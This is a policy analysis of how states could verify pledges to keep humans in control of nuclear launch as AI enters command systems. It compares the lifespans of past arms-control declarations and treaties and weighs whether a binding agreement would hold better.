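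Analysts can compare that intelligence with published doctrine. According to Su and colleagues, India has announced that only the political council of its Nuclear Command Authority can authorize nuclear use, while an executive council provides information for the decision. Evidence that an Indian computer could issue a launch order would therefore contradict that announcement. Official remarks can also show how firm a position is. In December 2024 the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He was describing the state of the technology, so his position could change as it improves.

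Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states discuss which features of AI systems they find destabilizing, and how the risks differ between parts of the command system. In such talks, a government could ask its rival what happens if the warning center loses contact with the leadership, and check the answer against its own intelligence. The answer might be false, but even an unconvincing one would be informative.

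No such talks are under way among the major nuclear-armed states, according to the Arms Control Association's July 2026 fact sheet. Any talks would also have less existing contact to build on, because New START's expiry ended the last binding arrangement for transparency about American and Russian strategic forces (Rakotoarimanga 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*). Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more broadly that adversaries must be open to a deal before the technical problem of verifying it becomes relevant.

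States could supplement these talks with exercises in which foreign officers watch a team receive a simulated warning, compare the sensors and decide what to report. A partial precedent dates from the end of 1999, when Russian and American officers sat together in Colorado Springs and watched shared missile-warning data in case the year-2000 computer bug caused a false alarm. An exercise could show that people are able to do the work in the time available, but it could not rule out an automatic mode that the host had switched off for the day.

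### Fail-safe reviews

A government may also fail to notice how automated its own system has become. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for new fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state. These are independent, periodic examinations of how well nuclear systems guard against accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that adequate testing is possible, and that human judgment is central to decisions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that AI may make all three assumptions false.

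In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, causing a false alarm. Lin thinks an AI combining all the warning sensors would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic exercise produces the same data as a real attack. To test for this, reviewers could feed a similar simulation into a new system and see whether officers have any information from outside it that would expose the mistake.

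Lin also offers criteria that reviewers could apply to each use of AI. A use is less risky if people have time to review the output, if they can compare it with a known correct answer, and if the rest of the system still works when the AI fails. Predicting when a missile part will wear out does well on all three, while choosing targets during an attack does badly on the first.

A government's review of its own nuclear command and control does little to reassure a rival, because the reviewers work for the government under suspicion. Publishing a summary would help somewhat, especially if it included the faults found. The review is mainly useful to the government itself, because reviewers can find gradual, unintended automation that foreign inspectors would not be allowed to look for.

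### Hardware and attestation

Physical barriers are easier to inspect than code. If only a person can operate a missile's launch switch, an inspector could confirm this from the wiring, without reading the missile's software. But an inspector close enough to examine the wiring might also learn a good deal about the missile's design.

Negotiators have solved a similar problem before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how the inspectors did this with neutron detectors. A device for inspecting launch switches could also check for a single thing, such as whether a computer can close the circuit. Nobody appears to have built one that rival governments would trust.

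Even a perfect switch would only prove that a person takes the final step in a launch. Launch crews are trained to carry out valid orders, so if a machine generated an order with the right codes, they could turn their keys without knowing that no leader had decided to launch. The switch would satisfy the "positive human actions" that Congress endorsed, but a machine could still, in effect, decide to use nuclear weapons. Governments would therefore need a second physical barrier where the launch order originates, which is also where inspection would reveal the most.

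Technical attestation might let inspectors check which program a computer is running with less access to the system. The computer would produce cryptographic evidence identifying the program without revealing the program itself. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "trusted execution environments", protected areas of a chip that could run only code both sides had approved. Inspectors could test a program there and later confirm that the same version was in use, so they could detect changes made after an inspection.

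Scher and Thiergart wrote about data centers for civilian AI, and even there they warned that existing chips might not withstand a determined government. They estimated that most of the methods they studied needed years of research, although one design for a tamper-resistant processor might take less than two years to develop and test. Verification would be harder in nuclear command, partly because many of the computers are older. No government would want a rival's device attached to a system that must work during a war, because the device might contain a hidden way to disable the system. Attestation also cannot check computers that the government has not declared.

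Inspection may still be more useful than the current state of AI research suggests. Fujimoto and Benz point out that researchers cannot yet explain the inner workings of neural networks well enough to satisfy experts generally. But an inspector checking for automated launch would only need to find out whether a model's output could reach the launch system without a person approving it. That depends on connections and permissions, which are much easier to test than why the model rated a missile track as real.

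### Whistleblowers

People inside the system can reveal things that no device can measure, such as a secret instruction or a leader's reason for approving a project. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective for AI agreements. Iraq's history offers some support for this view. Coe and Vaynman report that outsiders discovered most of Iraq's biological weapons program and parts of its nuclear program only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

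Governments cannot rely on chance leaks to learn whether a rival is complying. Few people would know about an automatic launch mode, and the penalty for revealing it would be severe. Whistleblowers would also expose some countries more than others, because an American officer could go to Congress or a newspaper while a North Korean officer could not. The absence of leaks from a closed state is therefore little evidence that it is complying.

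### How much checking is enough

Verification need not be perfect if cheating brings little benefit. In the illustration, a state that gains little from automation keeps its promise without any monitoring. This probably describes the United States, Britain and France, whose submarines can retaliate without an automated launch system. On this view, published doctrine, the intelligence that rivals already collect, and regular fail-safe reviews to catch unintended automation would be enough. Lin reaches a similar practical conclusion for a more pessimistic reason. He thinks states should manage their own use of AI because they cannot rely on agreements with others.

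The case for minimal checking is weaker if a government could switch on a hidden automatic mode in a crisis and reveal it to its enemy. The benefit would be large, and annual inspections would not help against a conversion that takes an hour. In the illustration, raising the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the chance of detection needed for a moderate gain from 11% to 78%.

However, the government would have to convince its enemy that the system existed. It would be announcing a secret machine after years of promising human control, and at the moment when it had most reason to bluff. Demonstrating the system would help, but could also show the enemy how to disable it. The objection is therefore less convincing for a dead hand than for software that speeds up warning or targeting, which helps its owner even if no one else knows about it. It also applies more to states with vulnerable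 forces, such as Pakistan, than to those with many submarines.

Answering the objection would require checks that slow conversion as well as detect it. At a minimum, these would be physical barriers at the missile and at the source of the launch order, with inspections frequent enough to notice their removal. If bypassing the barriers took 30 days of visible work, inspections every two weeks would give at least 16 days' warning. No nuclear-armed state is publicly known to have offered a rival anything close to this, and the security risks make such an offer unlikely.

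An intermediate position would accept partial checks, such as observed exercises and discussions of procedures. Coe and Vaynman defend partial monitoring in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which covered reactors and centrifuge plants closely but left out military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Iran might have rejected a deal that gave inspectors more access. Talks between India and Pakistan about how each assesses an incoming missile would also leave much unverified, but they could reduce each side's fear that the other had handed the launch decision to a machine.

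Some critics of arms control doubt that detecting violations would change much. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the US government is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, better monitoring would need to come with a plan for responding. Strengthening command posts and communications would be a safer response than automating in return, and a government could start that work with evidence too weak to prove that its rival had cheated.

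## How long past declarations and treaties lasted

Governments have often promised restraint over weapons, with and without treaties, and some of those promises covered activities that rivals could not observe. The record of these promises is the best available evidence on whether a binding agreement on human control would outlast a declaration. The evidence is hard to interpret because states choose what to promise and seldom commit to much that they would dislike doing.

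The table covers twelve commitments. A treaty's lifespan starts on the day it took effect, and any commitment's lifespan ends when a party openly abandons it or it expires. This can overstate how long states kept their commitments, since a state can break one in secret for years. For commitments still in force, lifespans are measured to December 2026.

| Commitment | Form | Checking by rivals | Lifespan | Ending or status |
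|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese no-first-use pledge** | Declaration | None | 62 years, from 1964 | Still Chinese policy |
| **Soviet no-first-use pledge** | Declaration | None | 11 years, 1982–1993 | Russia dropped it in a new doctrine |
| **First test moratorium** | Parallel declarations | Instruments that detect explosions | 3 years, 1958–1961 | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| **Later test moratoria** | Parallel declarations | Global monitoring, weak for tiny explosions | 30 years, from 1996 | Apparently holding, with disputes over tiny explosions |
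| **Presidential nuclear initiatives** | Reciprocal unilateral measures | Reports at first, then intelligence | 35 years, from 1991 | US steps complete, Russian steps in dispute |
| **Detargeting** | Joint political declaration | None | 32 years, from 1994 | No public withdrawal |
| **Incidents at Sea Agreement** | Binding agreement | Crews see each other's ships | 54 years, from 1972 | In force |
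| **Biological Weapons Convention** | Binding agreement | No inspections | 51 years, from 1975 | In force, though the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| **Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty** | Binding agreement | Satellites | 30 years, 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| **Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty** | Binding agreement | Inspections until 2001, and satellites | 31 years, 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew over a Russian violation |
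| **Launch notification agreement** | Binding agreement | Satellites see launches | 38 years, from 1988 | In force |
| **New START** | Binding agreement | Inspections until 2020, data until 2023 | 15 years, 2011–2026 | Expired |

### No-first-use pledges

On the day of its first nuclear test, in October 1964, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The pledge has remained in place through Mao Zedong's death, the end of the Cold War and the growth of China's arsenal from one bomb to more than 600 warheads. But it is hard to learn anything from its survival, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, including the United States, which has never made this promise. For much of the time since 1964, China also had too few weapons to gain anything from a first strike.

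In June 1982 Leonid Brezhnev pledged that the Soviet Union would not use nuclear weapons first. The pledge was easy to keep at the time because the Warsaw Pact had more tanks in Europe than NATO and could hope to win a war without nuclear weapons. East German military records that came to light after 1990 nevertheless included exercises in which Warsaw Pact forces used nuclear weapons early. In October 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev proposed that all nuclear powers jointly renounce first use, but the United States ignored the idea, according to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018). The pledge lasted until 1993, when Russia dropped it in a new military doctrine. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved and Russia's army was far weaker than NATO's.

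Russia soon made the same promise to China alone. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two countries signed a joint statement in 1994 on no first use and on not aiming strategic missiles at each other. They repeated both promises in a 2001 friendship treaty, which made the promises legally binding but no easier to check. Russia apparently wanted to keep the option of first use against NATO and saw less need for it against China.

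### Test moratoria

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a nuclear test ban and stopped testing without signing an agreement. The Soviet government said in 1959 that it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did. At the end of that year President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume but promised to give notice first. France, which had not joined the pause, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

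At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and within days it did. It set off dozens of explosions that autumn, including the largest in history. A program of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet officials must have been planning it while the pause was still in effect. U.S. instruments could detect an explosion but not the decision to resume testing.

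The nuclear testing moratoria of the 1990s have lasted ten times as long. Gorbachev announced a one-year pause in October 1991, a year after the last test Moscow has acknowledged. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* dates Britain's last test to 1991, the American halt to 1992, and the French and Chinese halts to 1996. All five countries signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty after it opened for signature in 1996, but it has never entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The restraint has therefore depended mainly on separate national policies for 30 years.

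The five have kept their promise not to conduct large nuclear explosions, which seismic stations around the world would register. A very small explosion might escape detection. American officials say that Russia has conducted experiments that produced a small nuclear yield, which the test ban treaty would prohibit. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* reports that in May 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia "probably is not adhering" to its testing moratorium, if the moratorium is understood to ban any nuclear yield.

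The United States has refrained from explosive nuclear tests largely out of self-interest. The State Department (2023) noted that, for more than twenty years, laboratory directors and military commanders had judged the stockpile reliable and seen no current need for such tests. The United States had carried out about a thousand tests before it stopped, more than any other country, so a general halt preserves its lead in knowledge.

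The US commitment sounded weaker by late 2025. In October President Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, although his energy secretary said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. On November 3 the American delegate told the First Committee that the United States was not pursuing ratification of the test ban and that some of the policies involved were under review, according to the United Nations transcript. None of the five is publicly known to have resumed explosive testing since then, and North Korea's September 2017 test is still the most recent that any government has acknowledged.

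### The presidential nuclear initiatives

The matching steps that Bush and Gorbachev took in 1991 removed more weapons than most treaties have. By Koch's count, the United States withdrew about 1,000 nuclear artillery shells and 700 short-range missile warheads from Europe. It destroyed all of them, along with another 400 held at home and about half of its naval tactical weapons. Moscow had a larger tactical arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* gives estimates for 1991 ranging from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) estimates that the two sides together withdrew perhaps 17,000 from service.

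The United States and the Soviet Union moved quickly on their 1991 pledges to withdraw tactical nuclear weapons. Gorbachev replied to Bush in eight days, whereas the START treaty on long-range weapons, which the two countries signed that summer, had taken nine years. The United States finished its withdrawals in 1992 but did not finish destroying the weapons until 2003. Its total stockpile fell by 49%, from 21,392 warheads at the end of 1990 to 10,979 at the end of 1994.

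The commitments were made in speeches, and nobody defined their terms. Gorbachev promised to move some warheads to "central storage", which many American observers took to mean storage far from operational bases. Koch thinks it meant only that a different branch of the defense ministry would control them. At first the two governments exchanged detailed progress reports, but Russia's became less informative and the exchange eventually stopped. In 2005 a Russian general told American officials that he could not say whether Russia would carry out all of its pledges.

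Since then the United States has repeatedly changed its assessment of Russian compliance. It publicly questioned Russia's record in 2005 but raised no such concern in its 2017 compliance report. In 2020 it concluded that Russia was keeping ground-force nuclear warheads that it had promised to eliminate. A report covering 2021 found Russia in compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. Russia said in 2018 that it had cut its tactical weapons by 75% and that the initiatives were still relevant, but several of its officials have denied that they remain an obligation. The pledges have never formally ended, but the two governments disagree on whether they still apply.

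The American officials whom Koch interviewed still considered the initiatives a success. They had been willing to take most of the American steps alone, so anything Moscow did was a gain. Allies no longer wanted new ground-launched nuclear weapons, the Senate had just refused to fund three missile programs that Bush then canceled, and some commanders thought conventional weapons could do the same job. Some of Gorbachev's steps were just as easy. The bombers he took off alert were not routinely on alert, and START already required the Soviet Union to eliminate the submarines he retired.

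In 2010 the Senate approved New START on the condition that the president seek negotiated, verifiable cuts in tactical weapons. Koch reads this condition as opposition to another round of informal steps. No negotiation followed, so the informal cuts are still the only ones either side has made to these weapons by mutual arrangement.

### Detargeting

The detargeting pledge of January 1994 resembles a pledge of human control more closely than any other entry in the table. A missile's computer can store several targets, and a setting determines which one the missile will fly to if launched. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin promised that by May 30, 1994, their strategic missiles would not be targeted at any country day to day. According to a White House (1994) statement, three of the four American missile types would hold no target. The fourth, the older Minuteman III, needed a constant reference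 for its guidance system, so crews would set it to an area of ocean.

Outsiders could not confirm the detargeting. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* reported that the two sides had not let outside observers check the new settings, and the White House said only that Russia had "told" the United States its own measures were comparable. *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative* (Waller, 1997) recounts that in January 1995 Igor Sergeyev, the commander of Russia's land-based missiles, told an American television program that he could retarget and launch most of his weapons "in a matter of minutes".

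The detargeting pledge had one real benefit, which was that an American missile launched by accident would fall in the sea. It did nothing to prevent a deliberate attack. American leaders claimed more for it. Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, said in December 1994 that Russian missiles "no longer target American cities or citizens". That was probably true at the time, but he had only Moscow's word for it, and Russia could have retargeted the missiles within minutes. Critics saw the problem immediately, and The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets* quotes observers who called the agreement "purely symbolic, totally unverifiable".

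Despite these weaknesses, other governments joined in, and Britain detargeted its missiles on its own. In May 1997 Yeltsin announced that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO members, but his aides quickly explained that he meant only that the missiles would no longer be aimed at those countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997). In January 2022 the five recognized nuclear powers reaffirmed that none of their weapons targeted each other or any other state. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and Putin put its nuclear forces on a special alert. No government has publicly withdrawn the pledge, but nobody outside Russia's command system knows where its missiles are aimed.

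The 32 years in the table therefore measure how long governments have kept repeating the promise. Repeating it was easy because a crew could almost immediately restore any military option the promise took away. A pledge not to automate nuclear launch is somewhat stronger if the state has no automatic mode to switch on, because it would have to build and test a system before it could break the pledge.

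### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the destruction of American stocks without asking for anything in return. His advisers doubted that the weapons were useful in war, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. He also supported a British proposal for a treaty. The Soviet Union and the United States signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but provides for no inspections.

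The Soviet Union was already expanding its biological weapons program under cover of a civilian drug organization, Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program, and Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Some former participants said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, so Nixon's renunciation had not convinced them, despite what the United States had given up.

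States that break disarmament treaties usually do so secretly and deny it. *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* finds very few cases since 1945 in which a state openly violated a disarmament treaty it belonged to. Even North Korea made excuses and claimed to be complying while it kept nuclear inspectors out. A treaty can therefore appear to be working when a major party is ignoring it.

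This case is close to a direct test of whether legal form matters, because it includes a unilateral pledge and a treaty on the same weapons. The American government kept its pledge before the treaty existed, while the Soviet government broke the treaty from the day it took effect. How valuable each government thought the weapons were predicted its conduct better than its legal obligations did. A treaty that required human control but had no inspections would resemble this one in an important way, because the forbidden activity would also take place inside secret buildings.

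### Three missile treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defenses against long-range missiles, on the theory that a country confident of stopping retaliation might be tempted to attack. The Soviet Union violated it by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. The treaty required early-warning radars to be at the edge of a country and face outward, but this one was 700 kilometers from the Mongolian border and pointed northeast across Siberia. Soviet officials said for years that the radar tracked objects in space, then admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate it. The treaty stayed in force despite the violation, until the United States withdrew for a different reason. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal because he wanted to build defenses against countries such as North Korea, which the treaty's drafters had not had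 in mind.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while inspectors watched. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. American officials later said that Russia first tested a banned cruise missile in the years after inspections ended, and in 2014 they publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty. Inspectors had visited only listed sites, so they might have missed a new missile even if inspections had continued.

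The United States withdrew in August 2019, after five years of complaints had failed to bring Russia back into compliance. Jens Stoltenberg, NATO's secretary general, said that a treaty "respected by only one side cannot be effective". American officials also wanted to withdraw because the treaty left China free to build missiles that the United States could not.

New START's limits outlasted its verification. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia stopped sending data after it suspended its participation in 2023. In the last data exchange of 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the limit throughout 2022, but judged that it was probably within it at the end of the year. Russia said it would keep observing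 the limits, and for the next three years American officials suspected it of exceeding them by a small amount at most.

During those years Russia considered its limit voluntary. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to it for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but the treaty ended in February 2026 without a formal agreement to keep the limits. In July, Kimball of the Arms Control Association warned that both countries could enlarge their arsenals for the first time in decades.

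### Agreements to avoid accidents

Two modest agreements have outlasted all three of these treaties. In 1972, after years of near misses and some collisions, the American and Soviet navies agreed to stop simulating attacks on each other's ships and to signal their intentions when they maneuvered close together. Officers from both sides met regularly to go over complaints. Under a 1988 agreement, each country gives the other at least 24 hours' notice of any long-range ballistic missile launch, including the launch site and the expected landing area. When Russia suspended New START, it promised to continue these notices.

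Neither agreement limits the size of anyone's forces. A captain who rams a foreign warship endangers his own crew, and a government that tests a missile without notice risks alarming a rival that can detect the launch by satellite. Each side also finds out quickly whether the other is complying. A promise of human control is also meant to prevent an accidental war, but a rival cannot observe in the same way whether it is being kept.

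### The argument over why states comply

Political scientists and lawyers have argued since the early 1990s over whether long-lived treaties restrained their members or only forbade what those members never wanted to do.

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, thought that nobody could measure how often states obey treaties in general. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that record into a compliance rate. They proposed assuming that states tend to comply, because officials save effort by following existing rules, negotiators fit treaties to their governments' interests, and governments feel some obligation to obey the law. When states fall short, the cause is often vague wording, weak administration or a slow transition. The sensible response is then to clarify the rule or help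 the state comply, and punishment is seldom useful.

They also explained why legal form might matter. The United States would have treated a new Soviet missile defense as a military problem if there had been no ABM Treaty, and made some limited military or political response. But building one while the treaty was in force would have been a betrayal, and could have damaged cooperation on everything else for years.

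The Krasnoyarsk radar gives this argument some support. The treaty clearly stated where radars could be built, which gave American diplomats something definite to insist on. The United States raised the breach for years and tied progress on new agreements to resolving it, and the Soviet Union gave way. By contrast, the United States has had no substantive discussion with Russia about the 1991 initiatives since the mid-2000s. However, the Soviet government that gave way on the radar was Gorbachev's, which wanted better relations for many other reasons.

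Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied to this school of thought in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They imagined a school board member who hears few wrong notes from orchestras that have cut their rehearsals by 75%, and decides that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras may have switched to easier music. States may likewise comply with treaties because they sign only those that require little of them. Studies of compliance then have a selection problem, because the treaties available for study are the ones that states expected to keep.

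To control for this, Downs and colleagues measured a treaty by its "depth of cooperation", or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states each start with tariffs of 100%. As a treaty cuts tariffs further, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from keeping the deal, so deeper treaties need harsher punishments. With a discount factor of 0.95, a cut of 5% holds if a cheater faces two periods of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

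Downs and colleagues found that the nuclear agreements of the 1970s did little to change what the two sides would have done anyway. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels but allowed the Soviet Union to finish those it was building. SALT II would have let each side's total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%. The INF Treaty and START required much larger changes, and neither provided for enforcement. Downs and colleagues admit that these two treaties are awkward for their argument that demanding agreements need enforcement. They suggest that the Soviet Union was changing so much that it might have cut its forces anyway, which is plausible but hard to disprove.

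Downs and colleagues give the Washington Naval Treaty, which took effect in 1923 and limited the size of warships, as their example of an ambitious treaty that failed. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each weighed nearly 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser were each 20% larger than announced. Downs and colleagues also mistakenly count the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which was 95% heavier than announced. Japan had left the treaty at the end of 1936 and began building the ship the following year. The other violations still show that states sometimes cheat deliberately on limits that constrain them.

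Another of their cases bears on how to write a rule about nuclear launch. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and ships discharged between 3 and 30 times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. A rule about launch hardware would similarly be easier to check than a rule about how officers behave. But no one could detain a nuclear command system the way ports detain ships, so the rule would lack that means of enforcement.

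Downs and colleagues say the school they criticize found that compliance is generally good. Chayes and Chayes, who belong to that school, had said explicitly that this was an assumption, so the criticism applies better to the school's other members. It still weakens the school's practical advice, because methods that work for easy treaties may fail for demanding ones. Downs and colleagues also concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have led to more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

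Most of the long-lived commitments in the table, including detargeting and the American test moratorium, required little. The INF Treaty required much more and ended after a violation. But the 1991 initiatives covered large numbers of weapons, and the United States completed its share. A demanding commitment can therefore succeed without a treaty when a government has its own reasons to carry it out.

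A promise of human control would not constrain the United States, Britain and France much, because their submarines give them little reason to automate. They would probably keep it whether it was a declaration or a treaty. It would constrain Pakistan or North Korea more, and its form might matter more there, but there is no comparable record to consult for either country.

### Statistical tests of selection

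Researchers can correct for selection statistically when they have many states and many years of data. The best-known dispute concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter, under which members that accept it promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. Beth Simmons estimated in 2000 that accepting the article made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the governments that signed may have been those already inclined to comply. After correcting for this, she put the effect at 13 points.

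Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reran von Stein's model without its correction for selection and estimated an effect of about 16 points. By this estimate, selection explains only about a quarter of the drop from 27 to 13, and other modeling choices explain the rest. They then compared signatories with similar non-signatories and found an effect close to the original one. Simmons was defending her own earlier result, but the reanalysis shows how much these estimates depend on technical decisions.

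Their theoretical point is more useful for nuclear pledges. A treaty can both select governments that intend to comply and make it harder for them to stop complying later, when conditions have changed and breaking the rule is tempting. Evidence that signatories were already willing to comply therefore does not prove that signing had no effect. In a later review of the field, Simmons acknowledges that the available methods for handling selection are "highly imperfect".

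Even a settled answer about the International Monetary Fund would be hard to apply to arms agreements. The Fund's rule against restricting payments covers dozens of countries, and traders notice when a government breaks it. Arms agreements have few members and concern secrets, and a violation could threaten a rival's survival.

### What twelve cases can show

The six commitments without legal force in the table have a combined lifespan of 173 years, and two of them have ended, which is one ending for every 87 years. The six binding agreements have a combined lifespan of 219 years, and three have ended, which is one for every 73 years.

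This small difference is no evidence that declarations last longer. If legal form had no effect, declarations would account for about 44% of the endings, and they actually accounted for two of the five. Even a count of four or more would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The real uncertainty is greater because these calculations treat the cases as independent, while most of them involve the same two countries and went through the same upheaval at the end of the Cold War.

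The comparison also depends on which cases are included. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Adding its 63 years to the total gives one ending for every 94 years of treaties, which makes treaties look more durable than declarations. Counting the Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention as an ending would bring that figure back down. Claims that history proves one form more durable probably depend on unnoticed choices like these.

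Russia dropped its no-first-use pledge when its army weakened, and the United States left the ABM Treaty when it wanted missile defenses, so neither the declaration nor the treaty held once a government saw a strong military reason to abandon it. The treaties did make it easier to tell when a commitment had ended or been violated. Other governments knew when the ABM Treaty would lapse and could point to the article that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated. By contrast, nobody can say when, or whether, Russia stopped observing the unilateral initiatives of 1991.

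## Whether a binding agreement among nuclear powers would hold better

History does not settle whether a treaty on human control would outlast the declarations, so the case for one rests on argument. It needs five premises:

1. A legal duty makes a commitment more costly to leave.
2. If a treaty binds every party, none has to fear being the only one restrained.
3. Negotiators can define the duty well enough to tell a breach from compliance.
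4. The other parties would notice a breach.
5. The nuclear-armed states would agree to it.

Greene (2023), in *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided*, describes a scenario set in 2050. Russia and China have automated parts of their command systems, the Pentagon drops its old promise to keep a human in the loop, and North Korea fields missiles that can fire when sensors detect a shock wave. Greene concludes that unilateral promises depend on time and circumstance, and that the nuclear powers need an agreement. But a treaty with an ordinary withdrawal clause would also let the United States leave in this scenario, so it would help only if it had kept Russia and China from automating.

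### What a legal duty adds

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, call law hard when it is binding and precise and when states let someone else, such as a court, interpret and apply it. Soft law is weaker on at least one of these counts. Governments accept hard law because it makes their promises more believable, and avoid it because it limits their freedom of action, which they guard most closely in matters of security. By this measure, even a treaty on human control would be fairly soft, since no nuclear-armed state is likely to let judges rule on its launch procedures.

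Lipson (1991) argues in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* that a government that ratifies a treaty publicly stakes its reputation on keeping it, and that governments prefer informal deals when they want speed, secrecy or room to change their minds. President Kennedy's 1962 promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis, was informal because he wanted to hide it from allies and voters. A promise of human control needs no secrecy, and the governments that made it want credit for it. Their main reason to keep it informal is therefore the freedom to change their minds, which is what a rival would most like them to give up.

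Nuclear treaties bind governments but still leave them much of their freedom to withdraw. Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its "supreme interests". It must give three months' notice and say what the events were. The ABM and INF treaties had nearly the same clause but required six months' notice. Each party judges for itself whether the condition is met, so any government willing to state a reason can leave.

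North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a notice period can give diplomats time to negotiate, but not reliably. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993, with three months' notice. In June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, it suspended the announcement after talks with the United States, which delayed its departure by almost ten years. In January 2003 it revived the announcement and said that only one day of notice remained, which left diplomats too little time to strike another bargain.

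Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. He sees exit clauses as a kind of insurance, because governments will accept more demanding duties if they know they can get out. But an easy exit makes the promise less believable. A hard exit looks better for an agreement on human control, because a state that never intends to automate gives up little by agreeing to give a year's notice before withdrawing, and a refusal would give rivals some reason to suspect that a state might automate.

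Notice periods for leaving a treaty run for months, though, while a leader who feared a strike on the capital would decide within days. In such a crisis, the leader would worry little about breaching international law, and a ministry lawyer would have almost no chance of stopping them. A treaty therefore has to prevent an automatic mode earlier, during the years needed to propose, fund, build and test it, when the lawyer has a fair chance of stopping a budget request.

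The United States can also leave a treaty much more easily than it can join one. Joining requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority, as George W. Bush did from the ABM Treaty. Congress tried to slow the exit from the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. A 2019 law required the administration to tell Congress 120 days before giving formal notice of withdrawal. The first Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department later called the requirement unconstitutional.

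A treaty on human control would bind the next American president less firmly than the Senate vote suggests, because a president could end it alone. It would hold better alongside a statute like the ban in the Senate committee's 2027 defense bill, which a president could not repeal without Congress.

### The fear of being the only one restrained

A treaty affects a government's choice only if breaking it brings a penalty. In the automation model's prisoner's dilemma, a state gains 1 by automating alone, so both states automate although both would prefer that neither did. Suppose a treaty adds a penalty *c*, in lost reputation and cooperation, for whichever state breaks it first. Automating alone then yields 1 − *c*. If *c* is greater than 1, each state does best not to automate as long as the other doesn't. It would still automate if its rival had, since a serious breach by one side can release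 the other from the treaty.

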